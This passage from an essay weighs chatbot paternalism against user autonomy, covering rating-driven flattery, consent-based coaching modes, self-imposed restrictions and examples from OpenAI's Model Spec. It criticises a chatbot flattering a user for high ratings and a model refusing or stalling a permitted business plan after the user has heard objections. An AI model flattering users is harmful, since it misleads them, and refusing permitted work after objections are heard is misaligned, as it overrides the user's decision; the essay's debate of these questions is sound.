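The best defence of letting users' verdicts decide is that, although users make mistakes, other people would be worse judges. Suppose that a user picks the better of two options 80% of the time, a system picks it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree in 26% of cases, and the user would be right in 8 of every 26 disagreements. Nearly a third of the system's overrides would therefore replace the better option with the worse one, even though the system is the better judge overall. A company's mistaken view of the good life could also affect hundreds of millions of people in the same way, whereas a user's mistake mainly affects her. And a company that can overrule its users for their own good can call whatever suits its business "well-being". OpenAI has a related worry that, if models decided which instructions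 to obey by the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

These are strong reasons against letting a system make people's decisions for them. They are much weaker reasons for maximising ratings, because the second premise is doubtful. The woman asked whether her plan was sound. A five-star rating for a flattering reply records her reaction to it, but she never decided that she would rather be misled. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she can still open the shop. John Stuart Mill, a leading opponent of paternalism, thought that pulling a man back from an unsafe bridge did not really infringe his liberty if there was no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Criticising the woman's plan interferes with her far less, because it is only a warning.

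A model would be paternalistic, however, if it refused to write the plan for the unsound shop after the user had heard the criticism and chosen to go ahead. The 2025 Model Spec includes a similar example, in which a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. A model that insisted on discussing the ethics first would violate the Spec, which allows polite objections but requires respect for the user's final decision.

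Comfort is a harder case. If a grieving man asks a chatbot to be kind to him and not to assess whether he visited his father enough, the chatbot should respect his choice about his own conversation. It can comfort him without telling him anything false. The case for respecting such a request is weaker if the father is still alive and hurt, because the first premise covers only decisions that harm nobody else. It is also weaker if the man is delusional, because he may not be able to make that choice.

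Consent removes much of the remaining worry, since the fourth premise applies only to people who haven't agreed. Someone who turns on a coaching mode has asked the chatbot to challenge her. People may also want to restrict their own later choices. Mowshowitz discusses a user who tells the model not to let him order sweets on impulse. Under OpenAI's rules, if he later asks for a lava cake, the model reminds him of his instruction, and it orders the cake if he explicitly overrides it. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to make such an override considerably harder. That seems right for someone who sets the restriction himself and knows how it works.

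Anderson and colleagues rely on consent too, and add that users should see brief reasons for any pushback and be able to overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. A mode that users must turn on also reaches few of the people it could help, and is especially unlikely to reach those who enjoy being flattered and see no problem. If a well-being mode proved no more popular than Meta's option to hide like counts, more than 99% of users would still use the ordinary chatbot. Making the mode the default would reach far more of them, but most would get coaching they hadn't asked for.
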